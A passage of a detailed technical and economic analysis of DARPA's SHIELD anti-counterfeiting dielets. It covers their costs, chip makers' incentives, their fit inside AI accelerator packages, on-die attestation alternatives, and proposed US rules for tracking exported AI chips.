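The slides also proposed using dielets earlier in manufacturing. A supplier could attach one to a blank wafer and check it as the wafer moved from step to step. A factory could put one on a reticle, the patterned plate used to print circuits, to help detect a swapped design. The dielet's circuit could also go in the streets between the dies, where it would identify the wafer until the dies were cut apart. The slides report no tests of these uses.

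### AISS moves security into the host

In May 2019, companies were bidding for Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), a program Leef also ran. It was part of the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, DARPA's five-year, $1.5 billion effort to reshape the chip industry. According to AFCEA, AISS would run for four years and build on SHIELD.

AISS puts the security circuits on the host's own die, in what DARPA calls a security partition. The design software would add them automatically. Security circuits take up area, use power and can slow a chip down, so the software would also help designers decide how much protection a product needs. Leef wanted to make security in chips "as common as fluoride in water", so it would have to be easy for engineers who aren't security specialists.

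The new program also covered more kinds of attack than SHIELD. Besides supply-chain fraud, it was meant to protect against reverse engineering, malicious circuits hidden in a chip, and side-channel attacks such as power analysis. SHIELD's dielet cannot protect its host from the last three.

AISS and the earlier proposal to build the dielet's circuit into the host's die both solve SHIELD's binding problem, but they work only for new designs, not for the obsolete chips in a broker's stock. With AISS, unless the designer adds a radio and an antenna, a worker also has to power the chip through its contacts to check it, which is much slower than holding a probe over a tray of loose parts.

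AISS therefore replaces only part of what SHIELD offered. To detect recycling, the chip would still need a way to record its age or past use, or its owners would need to keep good records.

### Was anyone going to use it?

Leef told AFCEA that a large defense contractor was considering SHIELD for tracking parts. He said the managers of a major new military platform were also interested, because they were starting from scratch and expected the platform to last for decades. He did not name the contractor or the platform. Managers of a new platform would be good first customers, since they could require dielets from the start instead of adding them to parts already in storage.

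DARPA was also working with chip companies that already sold security products, so that they could license the technology. Leef suggested other uses, including tagging medicines, rare wines and luxury goods. These uses would avoid some difficulties of chip packages, such as heat from soldering and damage to a working circuit. But a tag on a wine bottle would need its own way of breaking when someone removed it.

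These were prospects in 2019, and no licensee, product or system in service appears in DARPA's program summary or the contractors' documents. DARPA no longer maintains the summary, so later deals could be missing from it. Demand was uncertain because the companies that would pay for the dielets were often not the ones harmed by counterfeits.

Research related to SHIELD continued after the program. Ozcanhan and Turksonmez proposed their protocol in 2020, and Lee and colleagues proposed theirs in 2024. Georgia Tech was still working on packaging for similarly small chips in 2025, though not for detecting counterfeits.

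## What would dielets cost, and who would pay for them?

The silicon in a dielet would probably cost about a tenth of a cent. Installing the dielet in a chip, testing it there and running a key server for decades would cost much more. It is unclear how much of these additional costs DARPA's one-cent target was meant to cover.

Foundries sell chips by the wafer. In *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, uses a model to estimate a 2020 price of $3,984 for a wafer from TSMC's 16- and 12-nanometer processes. Northrop Grumman used a different foundry, but its 14-nanometer process belongs to the same generation. If a wafer yields 3.1 million dielets, the lowest count given earlier, the silicon in each one costs about 0.13 cents.

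CSET's estimate of the wafer price may be wrong. A cost modeler writing on the industry site SemiWiki found that CSET's figures for equipment and buildings differed increasingly from his own for newer processes. CSET's model sets all other costs and profit at about three times the equipment and building costs, so any error in those costs affects the whole price. But a wafer would have to cost $31,000, nearly eight times CSET's estimate, for the silicon alone to cost one cent per dielet.

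Other work on whole wafers is cheap for the same reason. If thinning and cutting cost $1,000 per wafer, they would add 0.03 cents to each dielet. Writing the keys would add at most 0.07 cents, assuming a machine that costs $100 an hour and takes 22 hours per wafer.

### What did the one-cent figure include?

DARPA set a target price of one cent in 2014, and it was still a target when Leef discussed it with Route Fifty in January 2019. Later that year, he told AFCEA that the dielet "costs less than one penny", but he did not give a production volume or say which steps the price covered.

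The figure can't be what the program paid for its prototypes. Northrop Grumman's second phase called for 1,000 dielets to put into components, according to RFID Journal. Even if the company had bought only one wafer, the silicon would have cost about $4 per dielet. Design work and masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit, would have cost far more. If they cost $10 million, they would add $10,000 to each of 1,000 dielets but only one cent to each of a billion.

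Leef's figure therefore makes sense only as a forecast for mass production. A foundry could make a billion dielets from about 320 wafers, so capacity would not be a problem, but finding a billion chips to put them in would be hard. A 2016 workshop on military electronics reached a similar conclusion. According to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), SHIELD could reach its cost targets only if commercial industry adopted it widely, but commercial firms were unlikely to do so until it was cheap.

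Leef compared the dielet with existing security devices that start at 25 cents. He did not name them, but security chips sold for circuit boards normally come packaged and tested, and their price includes the seller's profit. A bare dielet still has to go into a package, so it is fairer to compare the 25 cents with the cost of a dielet that works inside a finished chip.

### The cost of a working tag

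The table gives a rough estimate for a $10 host chip, assuming the industry tags a billion chips in total. The wafer price comes from CSET, and the two-second check is DARPA's target. The other figures, including $100 an hour for all machine time, are assumptions chosen to show which costs matter most.

| Cost | Assumption | Cents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | $3,984 per wafer | 0.13 |
| Thinning, cutting and writing keys | $1,000 per wafer plus 22 hours of machine time | 0.1 |
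| Design and masks | $10 million | 1 |
| Placing the dielet | 10,000 per hour | 1 |
| Testing the installed dielet | 2 seconds per chip, ten chips at once | 0.6 |
| Host chips ruined during installation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Requalifying the host chip | $100,000 per product, with 10 million sold | 1 |
| Running the server | $2 million a year for 20 years | 4 |
| Total | | about 9 |

On these assumptions, the dielet would still be much cheaper than a 25-cent device. The cost per chip depends heavily on volume, because the design and the server cost $50 million however many chips carry dielets. If the industry tagged only 100 million chips, the total would rise to about 54 cents per chip. It would need to tag roughly 240 million to match the 25-cent price.

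Requalification could be a bigger problem for military parts. Chipmakers test samples of a chip for reliability before selling it, and they may have to repeat those tests if the package changes. A $100,000 test program would add one cent per unit to the price of a product that sells 10 million units, but $10 per unit for a specialized part that sells 10,000.

The total does not include the cost of the package. In their slides, Bernstein and colleagues call for a custom package with a recess for the dielet, which would require new tooling, but they give no price. Gluing the dielet to the surface would avoid this expense but would be less secure.

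Buyers would also have to pay for checking parts. If a worker who costs $30 an hour needs ten seconds to pick up a part, check it and put it back, each check costs about 8 cents in labor, roughly as much as the tag. Checking a part at all 15 handovers in DARPA's Joint Strike Fighter example would cost $1.25. Automated probes would reduce this cost. Checking only a sample of each shipment would too, but sampling could miss a single recycled chip.

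### Sending chips to a SHIELD facility

Under SRI's supply model, a SHIELD facility would install the dielets in finished chips. Chip makers would not have to do the work themselves, but their chips would make an extra trip to the facility. One set of specialized machines could serve many chip companies, including those that could not justify buying their own.

The extra trip would cost more per chip for small shipments than for large ones. If shipping and repacking a box of 10,000 chips cost $200, each chip would cost 2 cents more. If it cost $50 for a box of 100 chips, each would cost 50 cents more. The model therefore suits parts made in large numbers, or parts expensive enough that 50 cents hardly matters.

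The chips arrive at the facility already packaged, so it can put a dielet only on the outside, either in a recess or directly on the surface. A recess gives stronger protection, but the chip maker would have to change its process by ordering a different package before the chip reaches the facility.

It may also be unclear who is responsible if a chip later fails. Workers at the facility have to take chips out of their trays or reels, and static electricity can damage a chip without leaving a visible mark. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Public Comments* (2012) similarly warned that makers might be unable to guarantee products that their distributors had marked with another kind of tag. SRI could have addressed this concern by having each maker approve the installation process, but that would have required more testing.

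SRI's slides also list services that could be sold alongside the tags, such as maintaining readers, managing product data, deactivating recalled products and helping companies prosecute counterfeiters. Income from these services could pay for the server long after the original sale. A one-time payment of a cent or two per chip would be a poor way to fund a server that has to run for 20 years, especially if sales of new dielets declined.

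### Why chip makers might refuse

Leef told Route Fifty that attaching a one-cent tag to something "whose provenance you want to track" seemed like attractive value. But the company attaching the tag already knows where its chips came from, and its direct customers have little reason to doubt their origin. The tag would mainly benefit people who buy the chips later, often through brokers, and the original maker earns nothing from those sales. More than half of the parts the Air Force uses to keep older equipment running come from this gray market, according to the 2016 National Academies workshop.

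The best first-hand evidence of how chip makers might respond comes from a dispute that began before SHIELD. In August 2012, the Defense Logistics Agency announced that microcircuits sold to it would have to carry a mark containing plant DNA, supplied by Applied DNA Sciences. Its *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* explains that the agency considered these parts at high risk of counterfeiting.

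The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the rule in two letters. It argued that changing established production lines would cost millions of dollars that makers would probably not recover, and that the mark could force them to requalify products. Since some chips sell for a fraction of a cent, the association called even a one-cent increase "insupportable". Less than 1 percent of the semiconductor market was military, so a maker might stop supplying the government. The association also objected to relying on a single company for authentication.

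The association's objections about cost, requalification and reliance on a single supplier also apply to SHIELD. SRI's plan for one organization to control the dielets would have given chip makers the same kind of dependence they had objected to in 2012. Some of the association's other objections would not apply to dielets, such as that checking a DNA mark properly required a laboratory and that a counterfeiter could copy the DNA.

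The military's small share of the market makes it hard to pass on the cost. If a maker sells 10 million units of a chip and 1 percent go to military customers, tagging all 10 million at 9 cents each would cost $900,000, or $9 for each military chip. The maker could tag only the military units, but if the whole industry did the same, the number of tagged chips would fall from a billion to 10 million. The design and server costs alone would then come to $5 per tagged chip.

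The DNA rule also shows how a mandate can backfire. An opponent writing in Electronics360's *Point counterpoint two views on DNA marking* claimed that the agency bought 90 percent of its semiconductors from authorized sources before the rule and more than 90 percent from unauthorized sources afterward. The claim is partisan, and other changes in purchasing may have contributed. Still, the association had predicted that the cost of marking would push the agency toward unauthorized sellers. The dispute was still going on more than two years after the rule took effect (McHale 2015, *DNA marking of ICs still causing discontent*).

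The Defense Logistics Agency eventually took over the work, and reported (2015) that it had begun marking microcircuits at its own test center in December 2014. This puts the cost on the organization that benefits, and a buyer could do the same with dielets. But a tag that the buyer attaches can only identify the part from that point on, so it cannot show whether the part was new when it arrived.

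### When does a missing tag mean something?

A tagged chip would be useful to a buyer from the start, because a pass is evidence that the chip is genuine. But counterfeiters could continue to sell untagged fakes as long as buyers accepted untagged parts. How suspicious a buyer should be of an untagged chip depends on how many genuine chips carry tags:

P(fake, given no tag) = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − t)]

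Here f is the share of parts that are fake and t is the share of genuine parts with a working tag. The formula assumes that no fake has a working tag. If 1 percent of parts are fake, the results are as follows:

| Genuine parts with a working tag | Chance that an untagged part is fake |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

If only half of all genuine chips were tagged, a missing tag would be weak evidence that a chip was fake. Even at 90 percent, a buyer who rejected every untagged part would throw away about ten genuine chips for each fake. Dead dielets make the threshold harder to reach. If 5 percent of dielets failed during assembly, as in the earlier estimate, then even with every genuine chip tagged, only 95 percent would have a working tag, and a chip that did not respond would have only a 17 percent chance of being fake.

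A maker could get around this by tagging every unit of one product from a certain date. Buyers would then know to suspect any later unit without a tag, even if other companies didn't use tags. A counterfeiter could respond by printing an earlier date on the package. That might make the chip harder to sell to someone who wanted new stock, but it would work well for obsolete parts, which buyers expect to be old.

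Defense contracts could also create a smaller market by requiring tags. Scott Suko of Northrop Grumman told RFID Journal in 2016 that the Pentagon's traceability rules might make defense contractors the first users. Contractors usually buy finished chips, so they would need to either persuade chip makers to install dielets or pay for a service like SRI's themselves.

### Would fewer fakes pay for the tags?

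Chip makers have a financial reason to fight counterfeits. SRI's slides estimate that US semiconductor manufacturers lose $7.5 billion a year to them. That would be about 5 percent of US chip companies' 2010 sales, which were more than $140 billion according to *Counterfeit Semiconductors* (Toohey, 2011), Senate testimony by the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association.

The estimate is poorly supported. The slide cites a 2012 work on radio tags and material from the market-research firm IHS, but does not explain how the loss was calculated. Also, not every fake replaces a genuine sale, because someone who buys a fake of a discontinued chip could not have bought a new one from the maker. The Semiconductor Industry Association found that only about 40 percent of the counterfeit products reported in one industry database in 2012 were still available from makers or their authorized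 distributors.

Even if the estimate were right, tags might not pay for themselves. If chips sold for an average of $1, sales of $140 billion would represent 140 billion chips. At that volume, the design and server would cost very little per chip, and a ruined host would cost less than in the $10 example, but tagging would still cost about 3 cents per chip, or $4 billion a year. If tags recovered all $7.5 billion in lost sales and half of that was profit, makers would gain $3.75 billion. If tags recovered only 40 percent of those sales, makers would gain $1.5 billion, about enough to pay for tags that cost one cent each, including installation.

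This calculation leaves out the damage to a maker's reputation when a fake with its name on it fails. It is also based on makers tagging every product, when they could tag only the ones that counterfeiters copy most. Selective tagging would bring a better return, though makers would lose some of the savings from producing dielets in volume.

None of the DARPA, Northrop Grumman or SRI documents cited here explains why chip makers did or did not license the dielet. Cost and weak incentives are a plausible but inferred explanation, consistent with later comments from chip companies. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Enabling a Resilient U.S. Microelectronics Ecosystem* (2024), Shawn Fetterolf of Intel said that security decisions come down to costs and benefits, and that government and commercial markets have different incentives. Chris Irvine of Qualcomm said that large customers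 such as cloud providers drove much of the company's security work. Neither was discussing SHIELD, but Irvine's comment suggests that a few big buyers could do more for adoption than a military mandate.

### Cheaper ways to identify a chip

Chip makers already mark each chip with a code that records where and when they made it. According to Toohey, US customs officers used to send makers photographs of suspect chips, and in almost 85 percent of cases the makers could quickly tell from the codes whether the chips were counterfeit. Customs began hiding the codes in 2008 because of concerns about confidentiality. Toohey asked the Senate to restore the old practice and to make contractors buy critical parts from authorized sources. Neither measure adds to the cost of making a chip. But a counterfeiter can copy a valid code, and authorized sources may not have parts that went out of production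 20 years ago.

DUST Identity, a company founded in 2018, makes tags from microscopic diamond particles. A worker can apply them by spraying, dipping or attaching a sticker. The particles settle in a random pattern that a scanner can record and recognize. Route Fifty reported that the company buys waste dust from the abrasives industry and treats it to create defects that hold identifying information, but did not give a price.

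Diamond tags avoid many of SHIELD's manufacturing problems because they need no circuit, antenna or recess. A stolen database would also be less damaging, because someone who copied the record of a diamond pattern would still have to arrange particles to match it. A worker can apply the tag to an old chip as easily as to a new one.

A surface coating is exposed to wear and sanding, and its diamond pattern does not record heat as SHIELD's planned sensors would. If a recycler removed a tagged chip from a board without damaging the coating, the chip would still match its record. To learn that the chip was used, the buyer would need an entry in that record showing that someone had already installed it.

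In an undated notice on the contracting site FedOps, the Defense Logistics Agency says it has used DNA marking since 2015 and asks companies for alternatives, with five-year cost estimates. The agency wants to trace individual chips to the vendor that sold them, even after they leave their original packaging. This is a narrower task than proving where a chip was made, and a surface mark may be enough.

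## Would a dielet work inside an AI accelerator package?

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train and run AI models. A dielet would probably survive in an accelerator's package, and a worker could read it before the package was installed. Once the accelerator is in a server, metal blocks most of the paths a reader's signal could take. Accelerators also cost far more than the parts DARPA had in mind, so the risk of damaging one matters far more than the price of the dielet.

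### What an accelerator package contains

AMD's MI455X is a current design. According to AMD's 2026 white paper, its package holds eight compute dies, two dies for cache memory and internal connections, two for outside connections, and 12 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An HBM stack is a pile of memory dies placed close to the processor. The plant that assembles the package has to join 24 pieces of silicon, counting each stack as one.

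Each cache die has four compute dies on top of it and connects to six memory stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. Neighboring pieces connect through an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring underneath them. AMD's earlier accelerators used one large sheet of silicon for this layer. The MI455X uses small silicon bridges where dies meet, which makes larger packages easier to build, as ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* explains. The interposer rests on a substrate, a small circuit board that spreads the connections out to contacts on its underside.

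NVIDIA's Rubin has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM and two compute dies, each about as large as chip-printing equipment can make in one exposure.

A dielet would fit easily. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* lists an older AMD accelerator as 76.8 by 72.0 millimeters and 4.9 millimeters thick. Its footprint is about 550,000 times the area of a dielet.

Makers usually either cover the dies with a metal lid or leave them bare and glue a metal frame, called a stiffener, around them to keep the substrate flat. AMD's white paper mentions neither, so a tag designer would have to allow for both. A cold plate, a metal block with liquid flowing through it, presses against the lid or the bare dies. Rubin is to have its own cold plate, according to Wccftech's *Here’s a Look at One of the World’s Most Complex AI Systems*. The contact has to be tight because these chips produce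 so much heat. AMD rated the MI355X, the MI455X's predecessor, at 1.4 kilowatts, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025 AMD Boosts Infinity Fabric* (2025).

### Where could a reader's signal get in?

A changing magnetic field penetrates only a short distance into metal. The field falls to about 37 percent of its strength over a distance called the skin depth:

δ = √(ρ / (π × f × μ))

Here ρ is the metal's resistivity, f the frequency and μ the magnetic permeability. For copper at Northrop Grumman's 5.8 gigahertz, the skin depth is about 0.9 micrometers. A copper layer in a substrate might be 15 micrometers thick, which would reduce the field to less than a ten-millionth of its original strength. A reader therefore can't reach a dielet through even one solid layer of copper, let alone a lid or a cold plate. At the 13.56 megahertz that contactless bank cards use, the skin depth is still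 about 18 micrometers, and the dielet's coil would pick up far less voltage than at 5.8 gigahertz.

Copper directly under the dielet would also cancel much of the field. The maker could leave an opening in the copper there, or turn the dielet on its side so the field runs along the metal.

The table shows how these limits affect the possible positions.

| Position of the dielet | Loose package | Mounted, with a cold plate |
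|---|---|---|
| Under a metal lid | Not readable | Not readable |
| On top of the lid | Readable if a spacer lifts it off the metal | Not readable |
| On top of the substrate, outside the lid or stiffener | Readable with an opening in the copper below | Perhaps, with a thin probe from the side |
| In the side edge of the substrate | Readable | Perhaps, with a thin probe from the side |
| On the underside of the substrate | Readable with an opening in the copper above | Not readable |

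The side edge looks like the best choice. If the MI455X is about as thick as the MI300X, its cold plate will be roughly 5 millimeters above the circuit board. A thin probe could fit into that gap if no mounting frame or tall component were in the way, but it would still have to come within a few millimeters of the dielet.

A worker would also have to take the server partly apart. AMD's rack holds 72 accelerators in 18 trays, each 48 millimeters high. To reach a dielet, the worker would have to slide out a tray, which shuts down its four accelerators, and probably remove a cover. The power and coolant connections at the back of the tray separate without tools. If each tray took five minutes, checking a rack would take an hour and a half, although the 72 checks themselves would take less than three minutes.

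The relay coils that Gong and colleagues designed to extend SHIELD's range might avoid this. The group planned to make them on a flexible material, and a thin strip of it could run from the edge of the package to a place where a probe fits. But the strip would make it less certain which dielet had responded, because someone could hide a genuine dielet near the strip and the reader would pick that one up instead.

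Ultrasound can travel through metal, and Gong and colleagues hoped to extend the range of their acoustic link from millimeters to more than a meter by using lower frequencies. Sending ultrasound through a cold plate would be difficult, because even a thin pocket of air reflects nearly all of it and the plate is full of liquid channels.

SHIELD's easiest case, a loose part in a tray, is also less common with accelerators. AMD sells the MI455X as a module with direct liquid cooling, so the bare package mostly travels between the packaging plant and the factory that builds the modules. A dielet could protect the package on that trip, but a data center buying finished racks would have little opportunity to use it.

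### Would the heat confuse the sensors?

NVIDIA's Rubin systems use coolant at 45°C, and the dies must be hotter than that to shed heat into it. If an accelerator produces 1.4 kilowatts and its temperature rises by 0.03 degrees per watt, a plausible figure for a good cold plate, it runs at nearly 90°C. Ordinary silicon circuits can work at that temperature, but they age faster. With the aging formula and the 0.7 electronvolts used earlier for DARPA's lifetime target, five years at 90°C ages a circuit as much as about 475,000 hours at 55°C, almost five times the target of 100,000 hours. A dielet at the edge of the substrate would run cooler and last longer.

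The heat sensor is a harder problem. Draper designed it to detect short soldering cycles, but an accelerator may run for years, long enough for even a slow charge leak to add up. If the leakage followed the same formula with an energy of 1.1 electronvolts, a common value for memory cells that store charge, 11 days at 90°C would have the same effect as one 90-second soldering cycle at 220°C. In an accelerator running steadily at 90°C, the sensor would then register the equivalent of more than 30 soldering cycles a year.

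The charge loss should level off below a certain energy, but Freifeld and Chaparala describe this as protection in "typical ambient environments". The heat tests they report are short soldering cycles. Testing whether the protection holds inside an accelerator would require keeping sensors at 90°C for months.

A sensor that did respond to operating heat might still be useful, because a buyer could use it to distinguish an accelerator that had run for years from a new one. The buyer couldn't tell whether the heat came from use or soldering, but either would be suspicious in a part sold as new and unmounted.

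Packaging uses up some of the sensor's range before the accelerator is finished. A plant typically melts solder when it attaches the interposer to the substrate and again when it adds solder balls underneath, and the module factory may do so a third time when it mounts the package. A dielet placed in the substrate at the start would go through all three cycles. If a recycler then removed the package, replaced its solder balls and mounted it again, the total would reach six, but Draper's published graph stops at five. A dielet inserted after the solder balls were added would start with most of its range intact. The 220°C Sandia sensor described in RFID Journal may use a film that can change only once. Such a film would also have to be inserted after the solder balls, because heat from the earlier packaging steps would trigger it.

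X-ray inspection is another difficulty. Packaging plants use it to look for bad joints hidden between dies, and a detailed three-dimensional scan would drain the sensor far more than soldering does. The plant would have to limit the dose, shield the dielet or insert it after the scan.

Large packages also bend when they heat up, because the substrate expands more than the silicon. If a package 77 millimeters wide bowed by 0.2 millimeters, the surface of a substrate 2 millimeters thick would stretch or shrink by about 0.03 percent. Silicon can normally withstand well over that. But Draper wanted its dielet to stop working under strain, so its engineers would have to set the breaking point above the strain caused by ordinary bending.

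### When a one-cent tag costs $30

On an illustrative $30,000 accelerator, a rise of 0.1 percentage point in packaging losses costs $30, or 3,000 times as much as a one-cent tag. Adding a tag could plausibly cause a rise of that size. If a plant had a 99.9 percent chance of successfully joining each of the MI455X's 24 pieces, 97.6 percent of the packages would work. Adding the tag as a 25th piece with the same risk would increase losses by about $30 per accelerator.

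| Accelerators lost because of the tag | Cost per accelerator started | Equivalent in one-cent tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $300 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $30 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.30 | 30 |
| 1 in 3 million | $0.01 | 1 |

The maker loses the full $30,000 only if it could have sold the ruined unit. If it had spare capacity, it would lose just the cost of making a replacement. Assuming that cost is $6,000, losing one unit in 1,000 would cost $6 per accelerator, still 600 times the price of the tag.

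Accelerator makers already worry about packaging losses. AMD builds its processors from many small dies because large dies are more likely to contain a defect. ServeTheHome describes this as a bet that AMD will lose less to bad connections between dies than it would have lost to bad dies. Such a maker would want strong evidence that a tag was harmless. Ruling out a loss rate of one in 1,000 would again require testing about 3,000 parts without a failure. At $30,000 each, those parts would be worth $90 million, although the maker could begin with dummy packages and sell the real ones that passed.

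A dielet that failed wouldn't ruin the accelerator, but installing one could, because a machine might chip a die or leave glue where it interferes with a joint. The plant could reduce this risk by putting the dielet into the bare substrate before adding any expensive silicon. If the substrate cost $200, losing one in 1,000 would add only 20 cents per accelerator, and the plant could throw away any substrate whose dielet didn't respond. However, installing the dielet this early would expose its heat sensor to every later heating step.

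### Room for a larger tag

There is little reason to use a one-cent tag in a $30,000 product. A one-dollar tag would add 0.003 percent to the price. A tag 2 millimeters square would have 400 times the area of a dielet and would take up less than 0.1 percent of a package the size of the MI300X. Ordinary placement machines could pick it up, and its coil could be much bigger. As a rule of thumb, a coil can receive power from up to about five diameters away, so the tag's range could approach 10 millimeters. The tag would also have room for public-key cryptography, which probably would not fit in a dielet.

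The tag could also have a few wires to the module's management controller. DARPA avoided wires so that host chips would not need a redesign, but an accelerator maker designs a new substrate for each product anyway and could include them. Data center staff could then check the tag over the network without pulling out trays, and could still read it by radio when the module had no power. The wires would also let the plant charge a heat sensor after the last packaging step, so that the sensor started with its full range.

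A bigger tag could also be harder to move. The tag in *A Packageless Anti Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub THz Wave Scattering* was far too big for SHIELD but would easily fit on an accelerator. It measures how waves travel through its glue between 16 combinations of openings in the chip, which makes the pattern more detailed. A maker would have to test whether soldering changed the silicone glue enough to make a genuine tag fail.

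None of this makes the tag part of the processor. Someone could cut the wires, run them to a tag in another room, and still get correct answers from it. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) raises a related objection, that separate security dies add cost and complexity and may attract attackers trying to bypass them.

### Identity on the accelerator's own die

A powered accelerator can identify itself with a key on its own silicon. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement of its identity and the state of its software. Caliptra, an open design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched in 2022, shows how this works. In simplified form, the steps are as follows:

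1. During manufacturing, the maker stores a random secret in the chip's fuses, which nobody can reset. The secret is encrypted.
2. Each time the chip starts, a small security processor decrypts the secret and derives private keys from it. The chip's other software can't read them.
3. The security processor calculates a mathematical fingerprint of the firmware before the firmware runs.
4. Someone who wants to check the chip sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number together with the fingerprints.
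5. The person checking uses the maker's certificate to verify the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved firmware.

Caliptra also lets the chip's owner add a second random value later, which protects against someone who copied the first secret at the factory.

AMD reports that the MI455X has a root of trust in its silicon, a built-in security circuit that the rest of the system relies on. The circuit supports SPDM, an industry standard for the messages devices exchange to check one another. NVIDIA says Rubin supports confidential computing, which is designed to protect data even while the chip is processing it. Customers of such systems normally use attestation to confirm that they are sending their data to a genuine, correctly configured chip.

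Attestation has large advantages over a dielet for an accelerator in use. An operator can run it over the network as often as necessary. It also covers the firmware, which a dielet cannot examine. Most importantly, the key is on a die that does the accelerator's work, so a thief can't move the key to a fake without moving that die.

The circuits are very small relative to an accelerator. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a PUF whose cells a designer can scatter among a chip's ordinary circuits. Each bit takes six simple logic gates, so a 256-bit identity needs about 1,500, plus a controller and error correction. The MI455X has 320 billion transistors. Like SHIELD, the paper's system, CITADEL, uses a remote database. It stores each chip's identity, keys and authorization status, and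 tracks the chip's life cycle to help detect recycling. CITADEL's security circuits are on the host's own die and reach the database over Ethernet.

All of these methods need power, and powering a loose accelerator isn't simple. An MI355X can draw 28 million times the 50 microwatts that DARPA allowed for a dielet. The security circuit alone needs far less, but in practice a worker has to reach it through a suitable board with the right supply voltages. A warehouse could buy a test bench with such a board, though it would be slower and more expensive to use than a handheld probe. A separate tag could also identify an accelerator that no longer worked, such as one returned for repair or sent for scrap.

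A separate tag can also be independent of the chip's designer. With attestation, the buyer trusts the designer to have built the security circuit correctly and to have protected the key that signs its certificates. Anyone who stole that key could issue certificates for fakes. A tag from another organization, with its own keys and server, would give the buyer a second piece of evidence. The independence would be limited, because the accelerator maker would still have to let someone install the tag and help enroll it.

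| | Dielet | Larger tag with wires | Key on the host die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without power to the accelerator | Yes | Yes, by radio | No |
| Works over the network in a running rack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can come from a separate organization | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Requires changes to the host die | No | No | Yes |
| Reports the firmware's state | No | No | Yes |
| Could move to another package | Yes | Yes | Only with the host die |

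DARPA's 2018 idea of building the dielet's circuit into unused space on the host's die combines some of these properties. Bernstein and colleagues showed the circuit on an unused input/output pad as an example. They also suggested keeping a ledger of results from the host's built-in self-tests, which a separate dielet cannot obtain. A dielet-sized area would take up about 1/80,000 of a die as large as one of Rubin's, so the silicon would cost almost nothing.

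The radio would be the weak point. In a package like these, the circuits on a die generally face down toward the interposer and the back of the silicon faces the cold plate, so a coil among those circuits would have dense wiring on one side and the cold plate on the other. An external reader might reach the coil through the back of a bare die before the cold plate went on, but not afterward. By then the accelerator would normally have power, and its existing root of trust could authenticate it instead. The built-in dielet would therefore be most useful on the short trip between the packaging plant and the module factory, and the chip's designer would control it.

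### Checking every die in the package

A key on one die identifies only that die. An accelerator's memory stacks usually come from a different company than its compute dies, and a third company may assemble the package. A dishonest assembler could pair a genuine processor with rejected or recycled memory, and the processor's signature would still be valid unless the processor also checked the memory.

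Tashdid and colleagues designed SAFE-SiP for packages that combine dies from several suppliers. They assume that the assembler may be dishonest and that suppliers don't want to reveal their dies' secret signatures. Each supplier adds a small circuit that produces a signature, scrambles it and calculates a fingerprint of the result. The scrambling uses garbled circuits, a cryptographic method that lets two parties compute an answer together without showing each other their inputs. The scrambling replaces each bit with a longer random-looking code, so with 64-bit codes, a 64-bit signature becomes 4,096 bits.

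When the finished package first starts, a trusted die from the company that designed the package requests a scrambled signature from each of the other dies and checks it against information from the supplier. It stores fingerprints of the correct results in one-time programmable memory. At each later start, it checks new results against the stored fingerprints and disables any die that doesn't match.

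In tests on five designs based on RISC-V, an open processor architecture, the added circuits increased the area by an average of 3.05 percent. The share would probably be much smaller on an accelerator, because the circuits would not have to grow with the die. Every supplier would also have to include them, which is a harder requirement to meet. Memory makers sell the same kinds of stacks to several customers and would need a reason to change their designs.

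SAFE-SiP checks where each die came from. Tashdid and colleagues acknowledge that a die would pass if a foundry added a malicious circuit without disturbing the signature. The method also needs at least one die that the company trusts completely, and the whole package must be powered.

A dielet would detect even less of this kind of fraud. A worker could use it to check, before anyone switched the accelerator on, that a particular plant had enrolled the package. But if the plant had used a bad memory stack, the dielet would still give the correct response.

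## What could package tags contribute to tracking AI chips?

In December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring companies to track advanced AI chips after export. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to add three bills on chip exports to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text, and none of the three bills was law.

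The Chip Security Act is the bill that deals with tracking. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to China (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

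A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would allow AI chips to be tracked through regular on-site audits, certifications by a US company that controls the chips, "ping-based" location checks, or other methods that the Commerce Secretary approves. A package tag could make the audits more reliable, but it couldn't show which country each chip goes to, which is what Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to learn when she said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A SHIELD-style tag has a range of millimeters and can't determine its own position.

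In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the reply can't have come from more than about 200 kilometers away over fiber. A chip's holder can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. CSET puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

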